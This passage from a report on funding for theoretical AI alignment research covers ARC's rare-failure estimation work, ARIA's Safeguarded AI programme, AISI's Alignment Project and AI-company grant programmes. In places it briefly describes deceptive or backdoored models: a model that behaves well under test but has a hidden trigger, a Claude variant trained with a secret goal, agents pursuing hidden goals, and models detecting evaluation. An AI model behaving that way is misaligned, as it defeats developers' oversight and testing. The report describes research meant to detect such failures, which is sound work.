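10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Estimating each condition separately takes about 3 million samples in all. Waiting to see a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

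ARC calls its general claim the matching sampling principle. Averaging a network's output over 1/ε² random inputs estimates its mean with an expected squared error of ε² times the output's variance. ARC believes that every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly the network itself, that would let an estimator do at least as well in about the same time. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that its estimate can't rely on unexamined inputs behaving like examined ones. Suppose the only information about a network's structure is a rough argument that the average output is 0, and the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator would count those 100 cases and keep its estimate of 0 for all the others.

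This rule would be strange in everyday life, but it suits the purpose because a deceptive model could behave perfectly on every input its developers tried.

The first version of the principle was flawed because the explanation could simply state the answer. ARC's revised version requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network. Another version addresses how to find the explanation. ARC hopes to build it up while the network trains, at about the same cost as the training. This would double the total cost, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

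ARC tested the idea on problems where no explanation is needed, because the structure is random. It first estimated the probability that a random direction falls on the correct side of several random planes. It then studied multilayer perceptrons, simple neural networks in which each layer feeds into the next. Its method, cumulant propagation, starts with statistics of the inputs, such as their averages and correlations, and estimates the statistics of each layer in turn. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that this beats random sampling when the layers are wide and the weights are random.

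This is a success, given that sampling is the usual method for such problems. But a network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has none of the behaviour that worries people. By the end of 2025, ARC had made only partial progress on a network with two layers of weights where only the second layer was trained.

### A former researcher's doubts

David Matolcsi spent a year at ARC and later joined the European AI Office. In *Low Probability Estimation*, one of a series of personal posts on ARC's agenda, he argues that estimating the probability of rare catastrophes may be impossible. His example is the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random words from the dictionary, will write at least 100 words and end with "I want to kill you". So many unlikely stories could lead to that ending that he can't see how anyone would add up their probabilities.

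The inputs also make the probability hard to estimate. Suppose a model turns dangerous when a prompt is extremely untrue, unkind and unnecessary, and each quality appears in 2 prompts out of 10,000. If the qualities were independent, the probability of all three appearing together would be 8 in a trillion. But people who write unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue ones, and analyzing the model may not reveal this. According to Matolcsi, ARC's answer is that the estimate needs to be only as good as what the model itself "knows". He tried hard for a year to understand what that meant and still could not explain it.

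He also describes a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of a particular enormous number, which nobody can yet calculate. Any realistic set of test inputs would give those factors an extremely low probability, so even a perfect estimate would show almost no risk. ARC acknowledges this problem and expects to need more sophisticated methods, but Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution. He had more hope for simpler versions of the research, which might improve adversarial training without producing trustworthy probabilities.

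The closest thing to a reply is *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account of the programme by one of ARC's researchers. He notes that Matolcsi wrote before much of the current agenda existed. This is partly fair, since Matolcsi's assessment of the evidence relied heavily on Wu and Hilton's experiment, and ARC has since outperformed sampling on random networks.

The post also partly addresses real-world inputs. Researchers may learn about these inputs from samples, because they aren't designed to mislead, while keeping the stricter rule for the model. That would help with common patterns, but less with a combination of three qualities that each appear twice in 10,000 prompts, because a sample of that size gives very little information about how they occur together.

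The researcher also acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. He writes that continued failure to understand one would be "a huge red flag". He can't say how ARC would detect that a model's good behaviour on some input had the wrong cause. ARC has also thought little about what the model should be aligned to.

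Christiano, who returned as executive director in 2026, estimates the programme's prospects in *Returning to ARC*. He thinks explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but that finding them is more likely than not to be much harder than training the networks. He sees about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He estimates that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

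In 2017, Dewey also gave MIRI's theory about a 10% chance of significantly helping, but he was an outside sceptic, whereas Christiano is judging his own project. The more useful difference is that, if ARC's approach is going to fail, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

### What the funders paid

In March 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $265,000 in general support for ARC. It followed this with $1.25 million in general support over two years. It explained both grants in much the same way, saying that ARC was looking for alignment methods that developers could use in existing machine learning systems and extend to future ones.

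ARC received another $1.25 million in 2022 from the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt that November. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC announced that it intended to return the full amount because the money morally belonged to the exchange's customers or creditors, even if the law allowed ARC to keep it. ARC set the money aside until the bankruptcy became clearer, and said it might reconsider if the customers and creditors unexpectedly got everything back.

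ARC called returning the FTX grant a particularly easy decision, since it had not spent most of the money and other supporters were willing to replace it. The grant therefore probably made little difference to ARC. A researcher living on a single grant would have found it much harder to return the money.

It is unclear how much of the 2022 money went into heuristic estimators, because general support could also have paid for a separate group then at ARC. That group tested AI models for dangerous abilities and later became the independent organisation METR.

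Open Philanthropy also funded work on ARC's questions outside ARC. Dunbar and Aaronson acknowledge its support through a grant to Aaronson for research connecting complexity theory with AI alignment. Aaronson, an established complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, did not depend on ARC for a salary.

### Were neural networks the selling point?

Open Philanthropy's stated reason for funding ARC suggests that the link to existing systems helped. Its advisers had doubted whether MIRI's theory was relevant to deep learning, but those doubts did not apply to ARC in the same form.

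Open Philanthropy made its first grant to the Alignment Research Center in March 2022, but Christiano and colleagues did not publish the idea of heuristic estimators until November, so that idea cannot explain the grant. Even in November, most of their examples came from number theory and simple circuits. The foundation was backing Christiano's broader plans for neural networks. It already knew him well because he had advised it, and unlike MIRI's researchers, he had helped it form its views.

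Timing also helped. For much of 2022, FTX's founders were giving away money quickly, and a new organisation with a well-known leader could raise over a million dollars from them without tying the money to a particular theorem.

ARC's two grants from Open Philanthropy total about $1.5 million, roughly a tenth of what MIRI received in general support between 2016 and 2020. The larger one came to $625,000 a year, half the rate of MIRI's 2017 grant. But ARC's theory team was also smaller. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, part of a 2025 survey of AI safety research, put the number of full-time researchers on this agenda at one to ten. Open Philanthropy published no assessment of ARC comparable to its 2016 review of MIRI. This is not a sign of greater confidence in ARC, because by 2019 Open Philanthropy was also saying little about its grants to MIRI.

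The connection to neural networks has more clearly changed who can judge the work. Few people were qualified to review MIRI's papers, but anyone with the necessary computing power can check whether ARC's algorithm beats random sampling on a given network. In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve the algorithm. Funders can't tell from the scores whether success on random networks will carry over to trained ones, but the contest lets outsiders compete with ARC on a problem that ARC chose.

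## British public funds for theoretical alignment research

In 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the no-coincidence conjecture, one of ARC's questions, on a list of problems it wanted researchers to work on. The list also mentioned logical uncertainty by name. Another public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has made two awards to Vanessa Kosoy for her learning-theoretic programme. These cases are the best evidence that public funders also take risks on this kind of theory, though neither body chose projects quite as an ordinary science agency does.

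### One director's plan for safe AI

At ARIA, a programme director writes a thesis about what a line of research could achieve and then invites proposals that fit it. Nora Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that a programme must seek a capability that "is unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". ARIA therefore considers a programme's counterfactual effect from the start, which NSF's usual criteria of merit and social benefit do not require.

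The Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million. Its first director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer who had spent years working out how mathematics could guarantee that an AI system is safe. In his plan, people formally describe the part of the world where the AI will act and what would count as safe there. The AI's controller then comes with a proof that it meets the safety requirement. A program can check the proof efficiently, so people don't have to trust the AI.

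The description has to allow for what people do not know. Suppose engineers know only that each of two power lines fails on between 1% and 3% of days, and that the lines fail independently. The chance that both fail on the same day is then between 0.01% and 0.09%. If the requirement is below 0.1%, they can prove that the system meets it without knowing the exact figure.

In April 2024, ARIA asked theorists for mathematical languages that could express such descriptions, requirements and proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Theory Call for proposals* (2024) said the mathematics should be "computationally practicable", which logical induction is not. ARIA chose 22 projects. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists one of them as "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", which Kosoy led at the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER). Sixteen of the 22 went to universities, including Tallinn and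 Pisa, and two went to independent researchers.

ARIA wanted expertise in imprecise probability, which represents a belief as a range or set of probabilities, as in the power-line example. Kosoy's work fits the programme because infra-Bayesianism also uses sets of probabilities. But ARIA expected the theorists to work together on a single, dissertation-length definition of the new languages, a much narrower task than MIRI had under its general support. ARIA now marks Kosoy's project and six others as closed. It does not say whether they finished as planned or list the size of the awards.

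The award supported a theorist whose wider programme touches on logical uncertainty, but it was hardly a grant for research on logical uncertainty itself. The ranges in ARIA's descriptions express uncertainty about the world, and a proof about the controller would leave no logical uncertainty to measure.

ARIA's other award to Kosoy looks broader. It funds the learning-theoretic agenda at CORAL, Kosoy's laboratory, and is still active. It is one of 15 "opportunity seeds" listed in ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, which are projects outside ARIA's programmes with budgets of up to £500,000 (about $670,000). That maximum is nearly five times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for CORAL in 2025, though ARIA may have given CORAL less. Other seeds went to Timaeus and to a project on eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that ARC once organised its research around. ARIA was therefore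 backing some of the same people and problems as the private AI safety funders.

### Cancelling an £18 million award

Dalrymple had also planned to give £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget, to a single nonprofit that would develop the machine learning the plan needed. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

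ARIA never chose a winner. In its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls telling two colleagues, shortly before applications closed, that he would probably not select any of the teams. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible, but quickly agreed. They called the chief executive, who approved.

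Dalrymple's reason was that the leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the capabilities he wanted to pay for would soon exist anyway. He applied the counterfactual test consistently, since the work no longer needed ARIA, but the decision also shows how much depends on one person's forecast. A director with this much freedom can fund a theory that a panel would mark down, but can also drop a whole research area after a couple of conversations. Teams that had spent months on their proposals could not appeal to a panel.

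The programme has since moved further from its original plan. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes how the agency dropped another planned competition, on using the technology in physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director and issued a new thesis in May 2026, while Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser. The programme now aims to build open-source tools that let large groups of AI agents write software and prove it correct. It invited proposals until 1 July for the most ambitious security-critical systems that can be verified today.

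ARIA did not change the contracts or funding of its theorists and toolmakers. But the new emphasis on proving software correct takes the programme further from logical uncertainty, because a proof removes the need to estimate whether the software works.

Taxpayers funded all of this, but the people directing it came from AI safety. Ammann had spent nearly a decade in the field and had founded a research organisation in it. ARIA shows that a government can take the kind of risk private donors take, though it did so by giving someone who already believed in the research the kind of discretion a private donor has.

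### What AISI asked about logical uncertainty

On 30 July 2025, AISI opened the Alignment Project, an international competition with £15 million in funding. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time", as Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reported.

Applicants could choose from a long list of research questions. One, in AISI's *Probabilistic Methods*, is which "categorical frameworks" could improve on "Heyting algebra valuations" as a basis for sound reasoning under logical uncertainty and without logical omniscience.

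A valuation gives every statement a value. Ordinary logic has two values, true and false, and "A or not A" is always true. In intuitionistic logic, roughly speaking, "A or not A" holds only if A can be proved or refuted. A Heyting algebra is a set of values that suits this stricter logic. A simple example has the values 0, ½ and 1. "A and B" takes the lower value and "A or B" takes the higher. "Not A" takes the highest value that gives 0 when combined with A by "and". So if A has the value ½, "not A" has the value 0, and "A or not A" has the value ½ rather than 1.

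Giving an unproved conjecture the middle value does not give it a probability, since A and "not A" then add up to ½ instead of 1. A more serious problem is that values in a Heyting algebra must respect implication, the same condition that forces ordinary probabilities for arithmetic to 0 or 1. A long calculation counts as a proof in intuitionistic logic too, so if the axioms of arithmetic have the value 1, the correct answer about the distant digit of pi also has the value 1, however long it would take to find. The reasoner is still logically omniscient about anything it could in principle calculate.

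AISI was therefore asking for something more flexible. "Categorical" refers to category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the relations between them and can describe many different logics. A good answer would let a reasoner hold sensible beliefs about things it has not worked out, while still combining those beliefs by sound rules. Logical induction offers one answer through its market, but AISI's suggested reading on the topic starts with Dalrymple's work and doesn't include the logical induction paper.

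AISI hoped AI systems could write their reasoning in a more formal language, with numbered claims and defined terms, so that people or other programs could check it more easily. The question about logical uncertainty was one of seven examples under that heading.

### Nearby problems on the list

AISI also asked for new methods for Wu and Hilton's task of estimating the probabilities of rare outputs. It was concerned that an AI system might misbehave only in the rare cases where the system could expect human supervision to fail. AISI wanted to know whether the same work could help people find situations that would make a model act maliciously.

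ARC's influence is even clearer in AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, which includes a topic on making heuristic arguments precise enough for a computer to check. One suggested project is to prove the no-coincidence conjecture. Another is to find methods, including purely theoretical ones, for estimating the probabilities of rare events. AISI wrote that "even a galactic algorithm would be great", meaning one that is efficient on paper but too slow to use on any problem people will ever have. By contrast, a reviewer in 2016 had objected to *Inductive Coherence* because of its running time, and NSF later returned proposals that had no plan for testing on real learning systems.

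Another question on the list concerns "debate", a proposed training method in which AI systems argue about a problem too hard for their human judges. Existing theorems about one version of debate give no guarantees for problems without a perfect answer, so AISI wanted a definition of honesty that would at least ensure that the system gives its best guess. It tentatively suggested that no small circuit should be much better than chance at telling the system's correct answers from its incorrect ones. This resembles the logical induction criterion, which also tests a reasoner against opponents with limited computing power, although AISI does not make the comparison.

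AISI added a "moonshots" category for researchers with a completely different approach and recommended reading a 2025 work by Alex Appel and Kosoy.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

The competition drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 of them and funded 60, about 7% of all applications. The Future of Life Institute had funded about one in eight applicants in 2015.

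The timetable in AISI's *How to apply* gave assessors one week, from 10 to 17 September, to judge the initial proposals. Each shortlisted applicant then worked for about a month with a "research sponsor", an expert who advised on scope, methods and budget. A separate panel assessed the final version, and sponsors could not sit on it because AISI did not want them arguing for projects they had helped to shape. This arrangement should suit theorists, who often struggle to explain in writing why a problem matters, though they had to pass the initial screening before getting a sponsor's help.

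AISI judged proposals on their relevance, feasibility, innovation and actionability, and on the team's ability to deliver. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a successful proposal had to pass on all five criteria. This rule can disadvantage unusual work more than averaging the scores would. If the pass mark were 5 out of 10, a proposal that scored 9 on four criteria and 2 on actionability would fail despite averaging 7.6, while one that scored 6 on everything would pass.

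A theory of logical uncertainty would probably be weakest on actionability, because applicants had to show how their results might lead to safer systems, better policy or other practical uses. But AISI had no preference between theory and experiment, or between immediate and long-term benefits, and it accepted research papers as results.

The payment terms suited institutions better than individuals, who may need the money for rent before it arrives. AISI paid monthly in arrears, provided that recipients reported on agreed milestones, and made advance payments only in exceptional cases. Independent researchers could apply, usually with a host organisation to manage the grant. AISI recommended 6 to 24 months for most projects but only 4 to 6 months for those it funded directly, which is very short for a theoretical problem, since nobody can predict how long it will take to solve. If recipients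 did not finish a project and had no good reason, a funder could end the grant or ask for some of the money back.

Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. By the time AISI announced the winners in February 2026, new backers had raised the total to £27 million. Ministers described this sum as available for research, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* later described it as awarded in the first round. If the full sum was awarded in that round, the average grant was about £450,000, far more than most independent theorists receive from private funds.

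### Did anyone win money for logical uncertainty?

Six of the winning projects give an idea of the range.

- LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is developing a "Scientist AI" in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a way to make the results of AI training more predictable.
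- Ben Van Roy, also at Stanford, is building a general mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system.
- John Duchi, Van Roy and Ramesh Johari are investigating what data an AI needs to learn people's real preferences.
- Three researchers at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen are studying whether models can tell when people are testing them.

Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes both of Van Roy's projects. ELLIS Institute (2026) reports that its grant will pay five full-time researchers for two years.

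None of these projects is about logical uncertainty as such. LawZero's comes closest, because the broader idea behind Scientist AI is that people could ask a system what probability it assigns to a statement, instead of getting the answer a person would give. But the funded work is mainly about judging how reliable information is and making the system's reasoning easier to inspect. Van Roy's award shows that AISI was willing to fund abstract theory related to catastrophic risk, which an ordinary panel might have found too speculative.

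Six projects are not enough to infer what the other 54 are about. The question in the call is good evidence that a public body wanted research on logical uncertainty, but it does not show that anyone submitted a strong proposal on the subject or received a grant for it.

### Whose money was it?

The Alignment Project is only partly a public fund. Besides AISI, its backers include ARIA, UK Research and Innovation (the main British funder of science), Canadian and Australian public bodies, and philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences. Amazon Web Services contributed £5 million in cloud computing credits at the start, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic would also provide computing resources.

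Microsoft and OpenAI joined in February 2026. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives OpenAI's contribution as £5.6 million, about a fifth of the new £27 million total, but gives no separate figure for Microsoft or the government. If the total includes Amazon's credits, OpenAI and Amazon together supplied about 39% of it. The competition is therefore weaker evidence about the government's own willingness to take risks than it would seem from the total.

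OpenAI said that no single organisation could make very advanced AI safe, and that it wanted to support ideas that people can pursue outside the leading laboratories. It also said that its money would affect how many projects won, but not which ones, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project as First 60 Grants Are Awarded*. This is plausible for the first round, since AISI had planned to make its decisions in November 2025, three months before OpenAI's announcement.

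However, the Alignment Project's rules let each funder review and score full applications by its own criteria, and restrictions on publication could vary with the source of the money. By contrast, Open Philanthropy could only observe the reviews when it helped pay for NSF's programme in 2023. Anthropic and Amazon backed the Alignment Project from the beginning, so they had more opportunity than OpenAI to affect the first round, but there is no evidence that either changed a decision.

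The advisers may have mattered more than the companies. AISI appointed seven experts to guide the project's direction and research focus. One was Bengio, whose Scientist AI had its own topic in the call and whose nonprofit then won a grant. Another, Zico Kolter, sat on OpenAI's board. AISI said it considered conflicts of interest when reviewing applications, and the experts' published role was to advise on the research agenda, not to choose winners. But advisers who shape the agenda can help their own fields without seeing any proposals. AISI acknowledges in *Our priority research areas* that some topics received more detail largely because its staff or collaborators had worked on them. MIRI had benefited similarly in 2015, when the Future of Life Institute drew on MIRI's agenda for the competition's list of topics.

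### No second round in 2026

When the government announced the first grants in February 2026, it promised to open a second round that summer. By August, AISI had said on the project's website that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. It gave no reason but said it expected to offer other academic grants.

The change matters for a subject as small as logical uncertainty because few people could have written a good proposal on AISI's question in the six weeks before the deadline, especially if they first learned about the problem from the call. A second round would have given others time to develop one.

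## Grants from AI companies

When OpenAI gave money to the Alignment Project, it let AISI choose the projects. Companies have more control over programmes they set up themselves, so two that began in late 2023 better indicate what they want outsiders to study. OpenAI launched the Superalignment Fast Grants, and four leading developers jointly started the AI Safety Fund. Neither is known to have funded research on logical uncertainty.

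### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

OpenAI formed its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. That December, it offered outside researchers $10 million to work on the same problem. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* describes grants of $100,000 to $2 million for academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals, and one-year fellowships of $150,000 for graduate students. Applicants did not need experience in alignment.

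OpenAI provided only part of this money. Its partner was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, whose organisation, Schmidt Futures, contributed at least half, according to a comment on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*. OpenAI had planned to offer more than $2 million as prizes but moved that money into the programme, according to a note on *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a talk by Burns, a member of the team.

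OpenAI emphasised three topics in the call. Weak-to-strong generalisation is the study of what a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor, which matters because people will be weak supervisors of superhuman AI. Interpretability researchers try to understand a model's internal workings, perhaps well enough to build a lie detector for AI. Scalable oversight means using AI to help people check other AI systems' work on complex tasks. OpenAI also listed several smaller topics and was open to others.

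A theorist could therefore apply. ARC's attempts to explain neural networks are close to interpretability, and debate, the training method for which AISI later wanted better theorems, is a form of scalable oversight. But OpenAI called alignment "a solvable machine learning problem", which was hard to reconcile with MIRI's view that people first needed a new theory of reasoning. OpenAI also advised applicants to describe concretely what they would work on and why it mattered for alignment, which MIRI could not have done for logical induction in 2015.

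OpenAI ran the selection for its Superalignment grants and promised decisions within four weeks of the February 2024 deadline. Its announcement does not mention outside reviewers. For 2024, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* lists 14 Superalignment grants totaling $4.93 million. Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley received $950,000 each, but half of the grants were for $200,000 or less. Academic institutions got 95% of the money, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, got the rest.

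These cannot be all the awards, because Oxford's engineering department also won one and the return reports no grants above $5,000 to individuals or foreign organisations. Schmidt may have paid for Oxford's award, or the payment may have come later. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) puts the acceptance rate below 2%. If that is right, the 15 known awards alone imply more than 750 applications.

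Oxford's project was on interpretability. OpenAI's tax return lists no project titles, so it doesn't show whether any of the other grants paid for theory. One of them, for $180,000, went to the University of Texas at Austin, where Scott Aaronson works, but the return doesn't identify the researcher. According to Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's grant for Aaronson's research there was $1.65 million over three years, about a third of the total value of the 14 grants on OpenAI's return.

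In May 2024, three months after the application deadline, OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just left, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) reports that OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years. The outside grants continued after the team was dissolved, since Oxford announced its award that November. OpenAI had hoped to continue the student fellowships after the first year, but there seems to have been no second round.

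### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Philanthropic partners, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, also contributed, and the fund began with more than $10 million. OpenAI's tax return shows that it contributed $1 million in 2024. The Meridian Institute managed the fund and administered its grants at first.

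In late 2024, the AI Safety Fund invited proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic (AI-generated) content. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grantees chosen from more than 100 proposals. They received over $5 million in total, an average of more than $450,000 each. The forum calls the review rigorous but does not name the reviewers.

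All 11 projects deal with particular risks or systems. The California Institute of Technology is using AI to detect dangerous proteins designed to mimic known ones. Morgan State University is comparing how well people carry out cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. The project closest to social theory, at the University of Toronto, studies whether groups of AI agents can regulate themselves by punishing one another.

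None of the 11 is about reasoning with limited computation. A theorist would have struggled to fit a proposal on that subject into any of the four topics, although ARC might have presented its estimates of rare failures as a way to evaluate agents. The fund had already supported an initial group of researchers, but these later topics were practical ones.

The Frontier Model Forum took over the fund after the Meridian Institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects" that address urgent bottlenecks. Such funding is almost the opposite of the general support that let MIRI change direction.

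### Cash, computing credits and access

Companies can also give researchers computing power or access to their models, which they can often supply more cheaply than anyone else. This help is worth much more to researchers who run experiments than to those who work on proofs. OpenAI's $150,000 student fellowship, for example, consisted of a $75,000 stipend and $75,000 for computing and research costs. A student working on proofs might have had little use for much of the second $75,000.

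Computing credits are more useful to theorists than they used to be, because AI models can now help find and check proofs. But most of the independent theorists who left MIRI needed a salary, which credits don't provide.

In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Fellowship for outside researchers, running from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support, mentoring and credits for OpenAI's models, but no access to its internal systems. In less than five months, they must produce something substantial, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. OpenAI's priorities include safety evaluation, robustness and the oversight of AI agents, and it is especially interested in "empirically grounded" work. The list is not exhaustive, so a theorist could still apply, but five months is little time to solve a problem like logical uncertainty.

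Two months earlier, OpenAI had made a good case for a different kind of programme when it explained its gift to the Alignment Project. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that leading laboratories are best placed to do research that needs their newest models and a lot of computing power. Outsiders have no such disadvantage in conceptual and theoretical work. OpenAI also wants someone to study ideas that would matter if today's methods stop improving as expected. Open Philanthropy had a similar reason for supporting MIRI in 2017.

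By this reasoning, OpenAI should pay outsiders mainly for theory and do the experiments itself. Instead, it asks outsiders in its fellowship to do experimental work without giving them the internal access that makes the company good at it. OpenAI's clearest support for theory came through a competition in which others chose the projects.

### Theory inside the companies

There is little public evidence that any AI company has its own research programme that grew out of work on logical uncertainty. Arb Research found in 2025 that OpenAI had several safety teams but no public alignment agenda, which makes this hard to check for OpenAI.

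The nearest example is Aaronson, who went to OpenAI to work on questions from complexity theory. One question concerns the gap between recognising a good picture of a cat and making one, which is usually harder. This gap is fairly small in machine learning, but complexity theorists believe that for some problems, checking an answer is exponentially easier than finding it. Aaronson wanted to know whether theory could explain the smaller gap, and whether debates between AI systems could widen it. Like logical uncertainty, this work concerns what a reasoner can do with limited computation, but it doesn't involve assigning probabilities to unproved statements.

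Paul Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021. While there, he contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements. Companies have since used this method widely. He published his work on heuristic estimators only after leaving to found ARC.

Evan Hubinger moved from MIRI to Anthropic. In 2023, he was developing a version of Anthropic's AI model Claude with a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible while appearing to serve the user. His team wanted to see whether standard training would remove the deception. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported that Anthropic did not believe a company could lead on safety through "theory and white papers" alone. Hubinger's project could show whether one training method removes one fault, a much narrower question than what makes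 a reasoner trustworthy.

### Do companies make good funders?

Companies see how their models misbehave before most other people do, so they should have a good idea of which problems are urgent. The AI Safety Fund's decision in 2024 to fund research on AI agents and cybersecurity looks sensible now that both have become much more important. Companies can also move quickly, though they don't always. OpenAI scheduled about three months between announcing its Fast Grants and deciding on them, whereas NSF aims to decide within six months of receiving a proposal. But the AI Safety Fund invited proposals in late 2024 and did not announce the recipients until after June 2025.

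The main worry is that companies will prefer research that is quick, helps their products or is unlikely to embarrass them. There is good evidence that they like quick results. OpenAI wanted concrete plans for its Fast Grants and offers a five-month fellowship, while the Frontier Model Forum wants narrow projects.

It is hard to tell from a list of grants whether AI companies favour research that helps their products, because their interests often overlap with good safety research. Apollo's monitors, for example, might make AI agents easier to sell, but they would also protect the public.

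The lists contain little evidence that companies avoid funding research that could embarrass them. The AI Safety Fund paid SecureBio to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. If they can, the results will reflect badly on the companies that built them. But philanthropists also contributed to the fund, and they may have wanted this work more than the companies did.

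A theory like MIRI's threatens companies more fundamentally, because it might imply that they are building AI by the wrong method. The published awards do not show whether companies would fund research on such a theory. The funders have not published the proposals they rejected, so it is possible that no one has applied for funding to do this research.

### Promised fortunes

Anthropic's seven founders have each promised to give away 80% of their shares. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, made the pledge public in January 2026, and Anthropic repeated it in a filing on 26 October, before its stock market listing on 19 November. At the listing price, the promised shares were worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. One ten-thousandth of that would be about $11 million, nearly seven times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended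 for theory in 2025.

But World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善* reports that the filing describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable. The founders have not decided when they will give the money or who will receive it.

Anthropic also matches its employees' donations of shares, though many employees cannot sell or give away most of their holdings until spring 2027. Some of the company's value may also reach theorists through Coefficient Giving, whose founders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic and moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that it "might grow a lot".

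Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. It has named workers who lose out because of AI as a possible focus, and has separately committed $200 million to study AI's economic effects, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* explains that Anthropic will own the fund as a limited liability company. Unlike a nonprofit foundation, the fund will not have to spend a minimum amount each year or file public tax returns. OpenAI's Superalignment grants can be traced today largely because its nonprofit had to file a public tax return.

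That nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI and owned 26% of it after a restructuring in October 2025. The stake was worth about $130 billion, but *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy) notes that much of this is not cash available for grants. The nonprofit gave away $7.6 million in 2024. It has since promised $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", without setting a deadline. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (WTOP News, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the foundation pledged $1 billion over the following year for a wider range of causes.

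The OpenAI Foundation has begun to spend more, but mostly on work other than alignment. In *Supporting Communities* (2026), it announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits that provide local services, arts or journalism. Its resilience programme is more relevant to alignment. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who leads the programme, wrote that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but he did not name the recipients. The programme also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and young people's use of AI, and the foundation describes its purpose as supporting "practical technical solutions". But Zaremba also wants to fund advances in "alignment science", which could include theory.

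Neither the foundation nor Anthropic's founders have publicly set aside any of this money for research on logical uncertainty. However, some of the people involved know the subject unusually well. Two of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI's papers in 2016, as did Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. A theorist would not need to explain the problem to them from the beginning, but might still need to persuade them that it matters for safety.

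## How funding has affected what researchers study

The fortunes that Anthropic's founders have promised to donate could change the direction of alignment research, so it matters how much earlier donations changed it. Most alignment researchers now study trained neural networks, and the largest philanthropic funder has favoured that work. The success of deep learning could have led both researchers and funders to favour it, so this doesn't prove that the funder caused the shift.

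### Three totals for one year

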